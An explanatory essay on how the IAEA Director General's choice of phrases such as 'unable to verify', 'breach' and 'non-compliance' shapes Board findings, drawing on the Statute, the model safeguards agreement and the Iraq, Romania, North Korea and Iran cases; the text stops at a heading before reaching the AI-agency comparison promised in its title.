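# How the IAEA Director General's wording works as a judgment of compliance, and whether the head of an AI agency would have the same power

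## Who decides whether a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Since 1957 it has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checked that states do not use the technology for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, under an agreement it signs with the IAEA. If a state seems to have broken its agreement, the Secretariat (the IAEA's staff, including its inspectors and lawyers) collects the evidence, and the Director General, who heads the Secretariat, reports on it. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, then decides whether the state has complied. The Board can report the case to the UN Security Council, the only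 body that can impose sanctions binding on every state.

### What the inspectors check

The agreements follow a common model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite as INFCIRC/153. Iran's version, *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, has been in force since 15 May 1974. A state with such a "comprehensive" agreement declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors measure and sample the material, compare the results with the operator's records, and leave cameras and seals behind.

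Under paragraph 28 of the model, the objective is to detect in time the diversion of "significant quantities" of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The phrase "for purposes unknown" covers diversion even when nobody can show that the material went into a weapon. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, so a rule that required proof of one would be useless. Carlson does not think that every gap in a state's nuclear accounting counts as diversion. Under the usual standard in international fact-finding, the Board needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not.

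A state's declaration has to be correct (the material is what and where the state says it is) and complete (the state has left nothing out). Inspectors concentrated on correctness for about twenty years, until they learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme outside its declared facilities. Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on safeguards at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, describes what followed in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board and the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all member states, repeatedly affirmed that inspectors must check completeness too. Rockwood finds the authority for this in paragraph 2 of the model agreement, which covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use. The drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to whatever the state chose to report.

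The comprehensive agreement gives inspectors few tools for finding what a state has hidden, mainly the special inspection. The voluntary Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, gives them more. A state that accepts it supplies more information and opens more places to inspectors, from uranium mines to waste stores. Where both instruments are in force, the Secretariat can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, none of the eight states whose violations had reached the Board had a protocol in force at the time.

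Some states maintain that the duty to check whether a declaration is complete comes from the Additional Protocol alone. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) also disputes Rockwood's reading of the model agreement, citing a study of the protocol's negotiation, where the need for new legal authority was a fundamental issue. Rockwood answers that the Board had settled the point before anyone drafted a protocol. That answer seems strong, because the Board is the body that makes findings. But if the critics were right, a Director General who reported doubts about the completeness of a declaration from a country without the protocol would be reporting on something the country never agreed to have checked.

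### Four steps in the Statute, and what happens in practice

The Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, has a single paragraph on how to handle a violation, Article XII.C. It lays down four steps:

1. The inspectors determine whether the state is complying, and "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General".
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors".
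3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred".
4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to every member state, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

Read literally, the Statute has the inspectors judge first and the Director General pass their report to the Board, which judges again. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes how far practice has moved from this. Inspectors now share the work with analysts who study satellite images, open publications and intelligence from member states. They all answer to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who decides whether a case is credible enough to take higher, although the Statute doesn't mention this post. The decision can be close, as it was with North Korea. The amount of material inspectors first found differed from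 what North Korea had reported by 60 grams, and only a difference above 100 grams technically counts as a "discrepancy". Heinonen, then an inspector, thought the Director General should be told anyway, because North Korea had been less than forthcoming and probably had more. The staff argued about it before they told the Director General.

The Director General then has a choice that Article XII.C does not mention. He can write to the government, call in its ambassador or fly to its capital, and if the state puts things right he may leave the matter there. Or he can report the matter to the Board, in person or in writing. Staff from the safeguards department and the legal and policy offices normally draft a written report together, but it goes to the Board as the Director General's own. Findlay thinks it was never realistic to expect the head of the organisation to act as a "mere post office".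 That seems right, because somebody has to filter out minor problems such as late forms and broken cameras.

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. Article VII puts him in an odd position by making him "subject to the control" of the Board while forbidding him to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, including the governments whose representatives make up the Board. Apart from an acting head for some months in 2019, four people have held the post since 1981: Hans Blix (1981–1997), Mohamed ElBaradei (1997–2009), Yukiya Amano (2009–2019) and Rafael Grossi (since 2019). Grossi was still in office in December 2026, when *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) covered a dispute over one of his senior appointments.

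Besides reports on single countries, the Director General sends the Board an annual Safeguards Implementation Report with the Secretariat's conclusions for all states. The Statute does not require this report, and the IAEA restricts its circulation. Bad news in it can be easy to miss. The summary of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records in one line that the Secretariat "was unable to draw" the broader conclusion for an unnamed state that had received it before. Findlay has urged the IAEA to publish these reports and to give more detail on each country, arguing that general assessments have hidden some poor records.

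Each Board member has one vote, and a finding of non-compliance needs only a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so a finding can pass with fewer than half of the 35 members in favour. The governors represent governments and prefer to decide by consensus. The penalties the Board can impose itself are mild. It can cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights.

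The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. It may also do nothing, and for some years it took no action on North Korea. The Board stays responsible for a case after reporting it to the Council. People often call this "referring" the case, which suggests that the Board gives up the case, but the Statute uses the word "report".

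### "Shall" and "may"

A case can proceed under any of four provisions: Articles III.B.4 and XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, and paragraphs 18 and 19 of its model agreement.

| Provision | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article XII.C | The Board finds non-compliance | The Board "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly |
| Statute, Article III.B.4 | A question arises that is within the Security Council's competence | The Agency "shall notify" the Council |
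| Model agreement, paragraph 18 | The Board, on a report from the Director General, decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification | The Board can call on the state to act without delay |
| Model agreement, paragraph 19 | The Board, having examined what the Director General reported, concludes that the Agency is "not able to verify" the absence of diversion | The Board "may make the reports" that Article XII.C provides for |

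Article III.B.4 does not require a finding against a state. Findlay suggests that it would suit a case where suspicions are strong but the evidence is not conclusive, or where a state withdraws from the NPT. Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand a state's cooperation without ruling on whether it has complied. The Board used that paragraph's wording against North Korea in 1993 and, as the IAEA (2023) recorded, against Iran in November 2022.

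Paragraph 19 goes furthest, because it lets the Board act when the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. But the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided, and must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state then has little recourse under the agreement. It can take most disputes to an arbitral tribunal, but paragraph 22 excludes findings under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes as a result.

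Lawyers have argued for decades over the two verbs. A Board that has found non-compliance must report it if the Statute governs, but can choose whether to report it if the agreement governs. David Fischer and Paul Szasz, two former IAEA officials, observed in a 1985 book that the agreements appear to make reporting "facultative", or optional, depending on the Board's own view of the evidence and the state's reassurances. Findlay sets out Rockwood's legal argument for the same conclusion, which is that the Statute is not "self-executing" and a state's safeguards obligations come from the agreement it signed. Some states with agreements do not belong to the IAEA, so whether they can be reported to the Security Council can hardly depend on a Statute they never joined. The IAEA's lawyers also treated reporting as discretionary in November 2003, when they advised that the Director General did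 not have to use the word "non-compliance".

The reply is that the Statute binds the Board no matter who has signed the agreement, and that paragraph 19 refers to Article XII.C. Carlson adds that the committee that wrote the model agreement in 1970 and 1971 feared the IAEA would rarely be able to prove diversion, so it wrote paragraph 19 to let the Board act on a persistent suspicion. On this account, "may" gives the Board an extra power without removing its existing duty. An older IAEA description of safeguards, in which the Board informs the Security Council in both situations, fits this reading. Carlson's main evidence is a 1984 review of the negotiations, which American participants prepared for their government. Participants from other countries checked it, but outsiders cannot test it properly because the official records are not available.

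Carlson's historical argument is probably the stronger one. But the Board has acted as though it had a choice about reporting: it found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and waited until 2006 to report the case to the Council. This long dispute also matters less than it may seem, because even on the strict reading, the Board must report only after it has made a finding, and neither text specifies when it must make one.

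### A term without a definition

The word "non-compliance" does not appear in the NPT or in the model agreement. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines it as a violation of the safeguards agreement, but the Glossary has no legal status, and Findlay calls its definition circular. Read literally, the definition would cover a late accounting form as well as a hidden enrichment plant. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) confirms that member states have still not agreed on a better definition. One problem, in Alvira's view, is that people can mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a secret weapons programme, although the Board can make a finding without such proof.

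The cases show how much room this leaves. By 2015 the Secretariat had reported violations by eight states. The Board found six of them in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It made no such finding about South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board regarded the breaches as very serious. (A further finding against Iran followed in June 2025.)

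Carlson tries to explain the difference by treating non-compliance as a "material breach", a violation of something essential to the purpose of the treaty. Diversion qualifies, and so does a refusal to cooperate that stops inspectors from doing their job. A failure to declare raises a presumption against the state, which the state can rebut. The kind and amount of material matter, as does whether the activity would fit a weapons program. Carlson sees poor training, regulators without enough independence and a weak safeguards culture in South Korea and Egypt. This explanation is sensible, but the Board has never adopted it as a rule.

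States had reasons to leave "non-compliance" undefined. Governments that write a definition know that others may one day apply it to them, and they worry about malicious or retaliatory accusations. In the IAEA's early decades there was also no earlier nuclear inspection system to copy. Later attempts to define the term failed. In November 2004 Australia told the Board that not every breach amounts to non-compliance, and proposed reserving the term for breaches with possible implications for international peace and security. Findlay objects that this is for the Security Council to judge, and that small amounts of undeclared material can mean different things, since they pointed to a weapons programme in North Korea but not in South Korea. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, worried that if the term were precisely defined, a majority might refuse to report a threatening case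 that fell outside the definition.

Findlay concludes that the Secretariat and the Board need the flexibility, while Carlson wants them to reach a common understanding, because inconsistent decisions could damage the credibility of safeguards. Until they do, the governors must decide each case largely on the Director General's account, with no agreed test to check it against. Some of them have no technical staff of their own. If he writes that a state "breached" its obligations, or only that he is "unable to verify" something, he may already have told them which decision the facts support.

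## What do the phrases in a Director General's report mean?

A Director General sums up a case using a small set of phrases. With them he can state a fact, admit a limit to what the inspectors know, evaluate what they found, or apply a legal rule to it. The Statute and the model agreement do not sort the phrases into these four kinds, but the distinction is useful because their legal effects differ.

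| Kind of statement | Typical phrases | What the Director General asserts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "did not declare", "denied access" | Something happened, or did not | None by itself, though it may be evidence of a breach |
| Limit of knowledge | "unable to verify", "not in a position to provide assurance" | The inspectors cannot establish something | The Board can use paragraph 19 if what they cannot establish is the absence of diversion |
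| Evaluation | "concern", "serious concern", "not technically credible" | How much something matters, or how believable an explanation is | None that any text defines |
| Legal characterisation | "failure", "breach", "non-compliance" | The state has not done what its agreement requires | None until the Board makes its own finding |

### Where the four kinds blur

"Did not declare" describes a violation only if the state had a duty to declare. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses "undeclared" only for material that a state has not declared "but is required to do so". The full safeguards procedures start only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. A state without an Additional Protocol that does not report the ore from its own mines "did not declare" it, but has broken no rule. If the Director General calls that ore "undeclared", he has made a legal judgment, perhaps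 without meaning to.

The effect of "unable to verify" depends on what follows it. Paragraph 19 applies only if the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons. If the Director General is unable to verify what a building was for, the paragraph does not yet apply. Some phrases come close to meeting the condition, as when the IAEA's 2023 report on Iran recalled that the Agency "would not be able to confirm the correctness and completeness" of the country's declarations. An incomplete declaration makes diversion possible but doesn't show that any took place, so a governor who wanted to invoke paragraph 19 would still have had to argue that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

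"Not in a position to provide assurance" is weaker than it sounds. The IAEA accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible" assurance. In the 2001 edition of the Glossary, it tied assurance that a state has no undeclared material to the state having an Additional Protocol in force. A Director General could therefore truthfully say this about any state without a protocol. The phrase may reflect the inspectors' limited powers rather than the state's conduct.

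Specialists can check some of the Director General's evaluations but not others. "Not technically credible" judges an explanation, which they can examine for themselves. When Syria said that uranium particles at a bombed site came from Israeli munitions, for instance, a laboratory could test the claim. Nobody can test "serious concern" in that way, because no legal text defines it and no published scale separates it from plain "concern". The phrase also doesn't oblige the Board to act. When the Director General applied it to South Korea in 2004, the Board made no finding. The only evaluation with a legal effect is "essential and urgent" under paragraph 18, and the Board makes that one.

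In a Director General's report, "concern" is about how important a matter is, while "breach" is about whether it broke a legal obligation. "Concern", "serious concern", "breach" and "non-compliance" therefore don't form a single scale of severity. A late accounting form can be a breach even if nobody is worried about it, and a pattern of evasive answers can be very worrying before anyone has identified a breach.

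"Failure" is the most ambiguous of the legal characterisations. "The state failed to report the import" can simply mean that the state did not report it, but most readers will understand that it should have. "Breach" clearly means that the state had an obligation and violated it. "Non-compliance" literally means the same, but it is also the Statute's term for what the Board must report to the Security Council. Even if the Director General uses the word, only the Board's own finding can trigger that duty.

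### What the Glossary defines

The Glossary gives the staff a vocabulary for problems that are still some way from a breach. The broadest term in the 2022 edition is a "safeguards implementation issue", meaning anything that needs clarification or follow-up. Three narrower terms matter more for reports:

- A **discrepancy** is an inconsistency within a facility operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of them and what inspectors, cameras or seals show. If nobody can explain it, the staff may determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing".
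- An **anomaly** is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or another issue that "frustrates or restricts" the IAEA's ability to draw a conclusion about the state. The examples include denied access, unreported changes to a plant's design and signs of tampering with equipment. Another example is the inability to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason".
- **Non-compliance** is "a violation by a State of its obligations" under its safeguards agreement.

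An anomaly may turn out to be innocent, whereas non-compliance is by definition a violation, even if an accidental one. In the usual process Carlson describes, the Secretariat may report an anomaly to the Board, and if it stays unresolved it could lead to a finding of non-compliance.

The 2022 edition is vaguer than its predecessor, which leaves the Director General more discretion. In 2001 the IAEA classed any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as an anomaly. Now a "significant inventory difference" counts as a possible anomaly, and the entry gives no figure. The older entry on non-compliance gave examples, including failure to declare material, obstruction of inspectors and interference with equipment, and said that in such an event the Director General "shall report" to the Board. The new entry is a single sentence. Neither edition is binding, but someone drafting a report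 about obstructed inspectors in 2002 could cite an official text that called obstruction non-compliance.

The definition of diversion, by contrast, became clearer. The 2001 entry covered removing declared material from a safeguarded facility and secretly using such a facility to make more. It did not mention material from a plant the inspectors did not know about. Carlson argued in June 2022 that if only declared material could be diverted, a state could escape the ban by declaring nothing. Four months later the IAEA published its new edition, which meets most of this objection by defining diversion as the use, for a forbidden purpose, of material "required to be safeguarded".

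### "Unable to verify" and "found diversion"

Carlson starts from the ordinary meaning of "divert", which is to turn something to a different use. Under a comprehensive agreement, that means using nuclear material for weapons when the state has promised to use it peacefully. The IAEA does not have to show that the material physically moved, and it may judge the intended use from the available facts. Some military uses are not diversion, because paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state take material out of normal safeguards for purposes such as submarine propulsion if it first tells the IAEA and makes an arrangement.

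A Director General who reports diversion is therefore making a positive claim that the state took material that should have been under safeguards and turned it to weapons or to a purpose nobody can establish. The IAEA has to show that this claim is more likely than not to be true.

"Unable to verify that there has been no diversion" is a claim about the evidence. It means that inspectors have looked, or tried to look, and cannot rule diversion out. This can be true whether the state has diverted uranium or only lost its records. The IAEA only has to show what it tried and why that fell short. The state then has to provide the missing reassurance. According to Carlson, the committee that drafted the model agreement thought the chance to do so protected the state, and that wasting it gave a further ground for acting against the state.

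According to Carlson, the Board can find a state non-compliant on any of three grounds. It can find that diversion occurred. It can conclude that the IAEA is unable to verify that there was no diversion, and that enough suspicion remains. Or it can find that the state refused to cooperate, in which case it need not decide whether diversion occurred. Findlay calls the second ground "constructive", or inferred, non-compliance.

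One objection to the route through inability is that it makes a state prove its innocence, and it is hard to prove that something did not happen. Carlson's partial answer is that the Board cannot reason that "we don't know the purpose and therefore it must be diversion". It must also weigh how far the state cooperated and whether its explanation is reasonable. This seems to me the right reading of the paragraph, but it leaves open how much suspicion is enough. The answer will depend heavily on how the Director General describes what is missing.

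It is also unclear whether the state must be at fault for the IAEA's inability to verify. In an older description of safeguards, the IAEA applied paragraph 19 to cases where it could not verify "owing to technical or other circumstances", which would include an accident or a war. The IAEA's lawyers took a narrower view in an internal note of November 2003, which Findlay quotes. They attributed the inability either to actual diversion or to some "action or omission by the State", such as denying access or failing to declare a facility. In 2013, the UN's security department advised the IAEA to postpone a visit to a small reactor in Damascus because of Syria's civil war. The inspectors could not check the material there, but in this case Syria had not refused them access. A careful Director General will say why the IAEA is unable to verify something, because the phrase alone does not show whether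 the state denied access or a war prevented the inspection.

Readers confuse the two claims in both directions. Some treat "cannot rule out" as "probably did". Alvira worries that people misread Board findings in the same way, and notes reports that Israel used the June 2025 finding to justify the air strikes it began on Iran a day later. Others treat the lack of an accusation as an acquittal. Findlay recounts that Iran and its allies have suggested that when a report left out an issue, the IAEA must have been satisfied with Iran's answer.

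Experts can also misjudge the standard of proof. In 2009 an international commission on non-proliferation complained that the IAEA demanded more than its own agreements do, since inability to verify is enough under them. Findlay replies that the Board has never required proof beyond reasonable doubt and has sometimes acted on grounds for suspicion. He cites Michael Rosenthal, who says that under paragraph 19 the Board "does not need to draw a 'guilty' verdict".

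### An invented case: 60 kilograms

Suppose a state declares 60 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, all of it at one fuel plant. (If the uranium is enriched to 60 percent, the plant holds 100 kilograms of uranium in total. The 25-kilogram significant quantity counts only the uranium-235.)

**The inspectors account for 57 kilograms.** The gap is 3 kilograms, or 12 percent of a significant quantity. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error, so the inspectors would naturally call the gap a "discrepancy". It would normally appear first in the statement on inspection results, a preliminary document that the IAEA sends to the state, usually within 60 days. The IAEA need not report it to the Board.

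The Director General could technically already write that he is "unable to verify" that nobody diverted the 3 kilograms, because paragraph 19 sets no minimum amount. But the drafters wanted to protect states from trivial complaints, and the phrase would alarm people more than the facts justify. I expect most Directors General would leave it out.

Two details could change that. If the plant keeps its uranium as sealed, numbered items, measurement error is a poor explanation for a gap, and some uranium is probably missing. A state can also divert small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, which the Glossary calls "protracted diversion". Nine losses of 3 kilograms, for example, add up to 27 kilograms, so "concern" would be a fair word for repeated gaps even if each one was small.

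**At the next inspection they account for 33 kilograms.** The missing 27 kilograms are slightly more than one significant quantity. Under the 2001 Glossary this was automatically an anomaly, and the staff would be very unlikely to call it insignificant under the current one. Time also matters, because the IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and pure uranium oxide in one to three weeks.

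Crossing the 25-kilogram line does not in itself prove a violation. The IAEA uses significant quantities to plan inspections, and Findlay notes that the Board accepted the figures only provisionally in the late 1970s and that some critics think they are too high. Still, the choice of phrases is much wider than it was at 3 kilograms:

- "The inspectors accounted for 33 of the 60 kilograms declared" is a fact, and any report should contain it.
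- "The Agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" fits exactly, and gives the Board what it needs to consider paragraph 19.
- "Serious concern" fits as well, but adds no legal ground for action.
- "Not technically credible" has to wait for an explanation. If the state says the uranium is in its waste tanks, and samples show that the tanks hold 2 kilograms, the phrase is justified.
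- "Breach" becomes defensible once the inspectors have ruled out their own errors and searched the rest of the plant. Either the declaration was wrong, or material left without the required report, or the state lost it and should have sent a special report on the loss. The Director General can know that one of these happened without knowing which.

The Director General's hardest choice is whether he can justifiably write "diversion". According to Findlay, the Secretariat relies on the words "for purposes unknown" to argue that it need only determine that the material cannot be accounted for. On that view, 27 missing kilograms of uranium might be enough. Carlson would want more, such as forged records, broken seals or research that only makes sense for a weapon. Carlson's standard is safer for the Director General, because a plant with terrible bookkeeping could produce the same gap, and a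 public accusation of diversion would be very hard to withdraw if the uranium turned up.

**On the third visit the state refuses entry.** The Director General cannot verify the 27 kilograms, and he can no longer vouch for the 33 that his inspectors saw last time. Yet the legal case is simpler, because establishing that access was denied requires no sampling. The Glossary lists denied access as a possible anomaly, and Carlson would treat it as sufficient for non-compliance if the refusal is not in good faith. This would hold even if the previous inspection had found all 60 kilograms in place, so a state can be in clear breach without any evidence that uranium is missing.

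A state may have a good reason to limit inspectors' access, such as a serious safety problem. Paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement then requires it to work out promptly with the IAEA how the inspectors can do their job in the meantime, and the Director General must report the arrangement to the Board. Carlson wrote in 2022 that no state had used this provision. A state that wants to gain time can more easily say that the proposed date is inconvenient.

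In February 2010, after Syria had declined an inspection at the Damascus reactor, IAEA governors asked at a briefing whether this violated Syria's agreement. According to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, the legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, answered that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations", then quickly added that he understood talks about a new date were under way. Diplomats in the room thought he had stopped himself just before saying "violation". Heinonen, by then the head of safeguards, said privately that he would have called it non-compliance.

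## Must the Director General call a breach "non-compliance"?

No IAEA text specifies which word the Director General must use, and since 2003 the IAEA's lawyers have held that he may leave out "non-compliance". Rautenbach's caution in 2010 fits that advice, but it would have looked odd in the early 1990s. Hans Blix used the word for all three states he reported to the Board for violating their agreements (Iraq, Romania and North Korea).

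### Iraq and Romania

Before 1991 the Secretariat had brought the Board a specific verification problem only once. In September 1981 Director General Sigvard Eklund said that the staff could not verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. The agreements covered only particular plants, and Pakistan had begun to make its own fuel outside safeguards. Findlay recounts that Eklund made clear he was not reporting a breach. Both governments accepted extra safeguards within nine months. So the IAEA already distinguished between being unable to verify compliance and finding a breach ten years before anyone had to argue about the difference.

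The Iraq case began in the Security Council, whose Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the Gulf War. The resolution assigned the nuclear inspections to Blix personally, partly to keep the Board out of the matter, because Iraq was a member. Blix reported to the Board anyway, since Iraq still had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

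He worded his July 1991 reports to the two bodies differently, although both drew on the same inspections. He described "evidence" of various activities to the Council but made no judgment on compliance. In his report to the Board, he put "Non-Compliance by Iraq" in the title and concluded that Iraq had "not been in compliance" with its agreement. The Board agreed by 31 votes to 1, with Iraq voting against and three members abstaining. This was the IAEA's first finding of non-compliance.

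Romania's violation was tiny by comparison. In 1985, under Nicolae Ceaușescu, a research institute separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, without declaring it. The government that followed discovered this in 1992 and asked the IAEA to inspect. Blix told the Board on 16 June 1992, in an oral report only. He said he was acting under Article XII.C, which required him to report "any non-compliance", and that small amounts did not excuse a state from keeping to its agreement. The next day the Board's chair announced that the Board was satisfied with Romania's corrections and wanted the Security Council told "for information purposes".

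Nobody in Vienna had a reason to object to the word "non-compliance". The new government was exposing its predecessor, and ElBaradei later wrote that it wanted to discredit the former Communist president. But the case suggests that Blix treated the word as the ordinary name for any violation worth reporting to the Board, whether or not it threatened anyone.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial declaration, in which it said it had separated a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990, at an unfinished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

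Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves radioactive waste, so analysts can check whether samples of the plutonium and the waste belong together. North Korea's did not, and Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in his briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had both plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown to anyone. The samples also suggested that it had separated plutonium in several campaigns rather than one, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

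The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two possible waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. One was a building that IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. They had seen a single storey with military equipment in it, but pictures taken during construction showed another floor underneath. The other had the layout of a waste store, and somebody had recently covered it with earth and planted trees and shrubs on top.

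Blix first asked for a "visit" to the two sites, because he thought North Korea would accept this more easily than a formal special inspection, which the IAEA had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea answered that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. After two more rounds of talks failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

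Later that month Blix took the matter to the Board, which met in closed session. He told the governors that his staff could not confirm that North Korea's declaration was correct and complete, but he did not yet call this non-compliance. On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote, although Brazil, China, India and Russia had earlier opposed ordering a special inspection. In the resolution, the Board noted "significant inconsistencies" and called access to the two sites "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18. It did not find North Korea in non-compliance or yet use the phrase "not able to verify". It gave Blix a month to report back.

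On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. A week later, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix warned it by cable that if the inspectors did not get access, he would have "no choice but to report non-compliance" when the Board met on 31 March. North Korea again refused to discuss a special inspection, and Blix reported non-compliance to the Board.

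In his report of 31 March, Blix wrote that North Korea "continues to be in non-compliance with its general obligation to co-operate", and with four more specific articles on access and inspections. As a result, he wrote, the IAEA was "unable to verify that there has been no diversion". He was careful to accuse North Korea of refusing access, which he could prove from its own telexes, and not of hiding plutonium, which he could only infer from the samples.

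The Board followed him closely. In the IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993), it made two separate findings:

- "based on the Report of the Director General", North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement;
- "pursuant to Article 19" of that agreement (the same text as paragraph 19 of the model), the IAEA was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion.

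The Board then reported both findings to the Security Council, "as required by" Article XII.C and "in accordance with" Article 19. The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and four states abstaining. Findlay thinks the Board was probably "covering all bases", and this seems likely, since citing both texts satisfied the duty to report whichever one governed it. In June 1994, after North Korea had unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that frustrated verification, Blix wrote that the country was "continuing to widen its non-compliance", and the Board used his phrase in its next resolution.

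Blix's claim that he had "no choice" was true only in a limited sense. The inconsistencies had begun to emerge in July 1992. Blix decided to start with informal visits, to tell the Board in February only that he could not confirm the declaration, and to keep "non-compliance" for a date he had announced to North Korea in advance. He was already choosing when to use the word. Ten years later, the lawyers added the option of not using it at all.

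### The legal advice of 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, and during 2003 inspectors learned of much more that Iran had not reported. The American government wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, so it pressed the Secretariat to write "non-compliance", believing that the Statute would then automatically require the report. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. According to Heinonen, some member states pressed the Secretariat to leave the word out.

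Rockwood told Findlay that the question had not come up before because, in the three earlier cases, the Board had generally accepted both that non-compliance had occurred and that the Security Council should know. This time the governors disagreed, and ElBaradei, who had his own reasons to be cautious, asked the IAEA's legal office whether he had to use the word "non-compliance".

The lawyers went through the Statute, the successive types of safeguards agreement and the earlier cases. As Findlay (2016) summarises in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, they concluded that the Director General had discretion over reporting non-compliance to the Board, including the timing, and did not have to use that word. They also concluded that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same thing.

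On 10 November 2003 ElBaradei accordingly reported "breaches" by Iran of its "obligation to comply" with the agreement. The Board was so divided over its response that it adjourned for four days. This had never happened before, according to the British American Security Information Council (BASIC, 2018). The United States lowered its demands over the weekend, and on 26 November the Board adopted a resolution that repeated ElBaradei's terms and did not use the word "non-compliance".

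Two days later the Secretariat produced an informal, unnumbered note on the relationship between paragraph 19 and Article XII.C. The lawyers argued from the records of the committee that drafted the model agreement. In their view, the committee meant to preserve the IAEA's rights under Article XII.C while giving it "greater flexibility" in the conclusions it could reach and their consequences. Paragraph 19 therefore also covered cases in which the IAEA "may not be able to prove non-compliance, but where a suspicion remained". The Board could act on such a case without first finding non-compliance. Even if it did find non-compliance, reporting it to the Security Council was "discretionary, and that discretion lies with the Board".

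According to Findlay, the Secretariat did not share this legal conclusion with the Board, which is strange because much of it concerned the Board's own powers. The IAEA's lawyers thought that a finding of non-compliance would not force a report to the Council. A governor who believed otherwise in 2003 had good reason to fight over the word.

The advice is easy to defend on the choice of word. Article XII.C obliges the Director General to pass on a report of non-compliance but does not prescribe his wording, and paragraph 19 refers only to "relevant information" that he reports. His freedom to decide whether to report at all is harder to reconcile with Article XII.C, which applies to "any" non-compliance. The usual answer is that somebody has to screen out trivial violations. That would justify leaving out a late form but not Iran's enrichment programme. ElBaradei did report that programme,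 so the Iran case never tested this part of the advice.

If the three terms are synonyms, a Director General who writes "breach" makes the same accusation as one who writes "non-compliance", and avoiding "non-compliance" can only matter for its political effect. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Safeguards Department when the lawyers gave their advice, agrees that the terms are synonymous, and in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) he calls the choice between them "a distinction without a difference".

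After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran claimed that the decision had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". Goldschmidt considers this plainly wrong, and complained in 2009 that the IAEA had not officially rebutted it. The lawyers had answered the point in 2003, but only in an internal note.

Goldschmidt wants the Board to declare that it will treat every special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance, unless the Director General explicitly states otherwise. Findlay objects that the Director General could state otherwise each time, so little would change. But under Goldschmidt's rule the Director General would have to say openly that a case did not amount to non-compliance, which is harder than leaving the term "non-compliance" out of a report.

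### How a report takes shape

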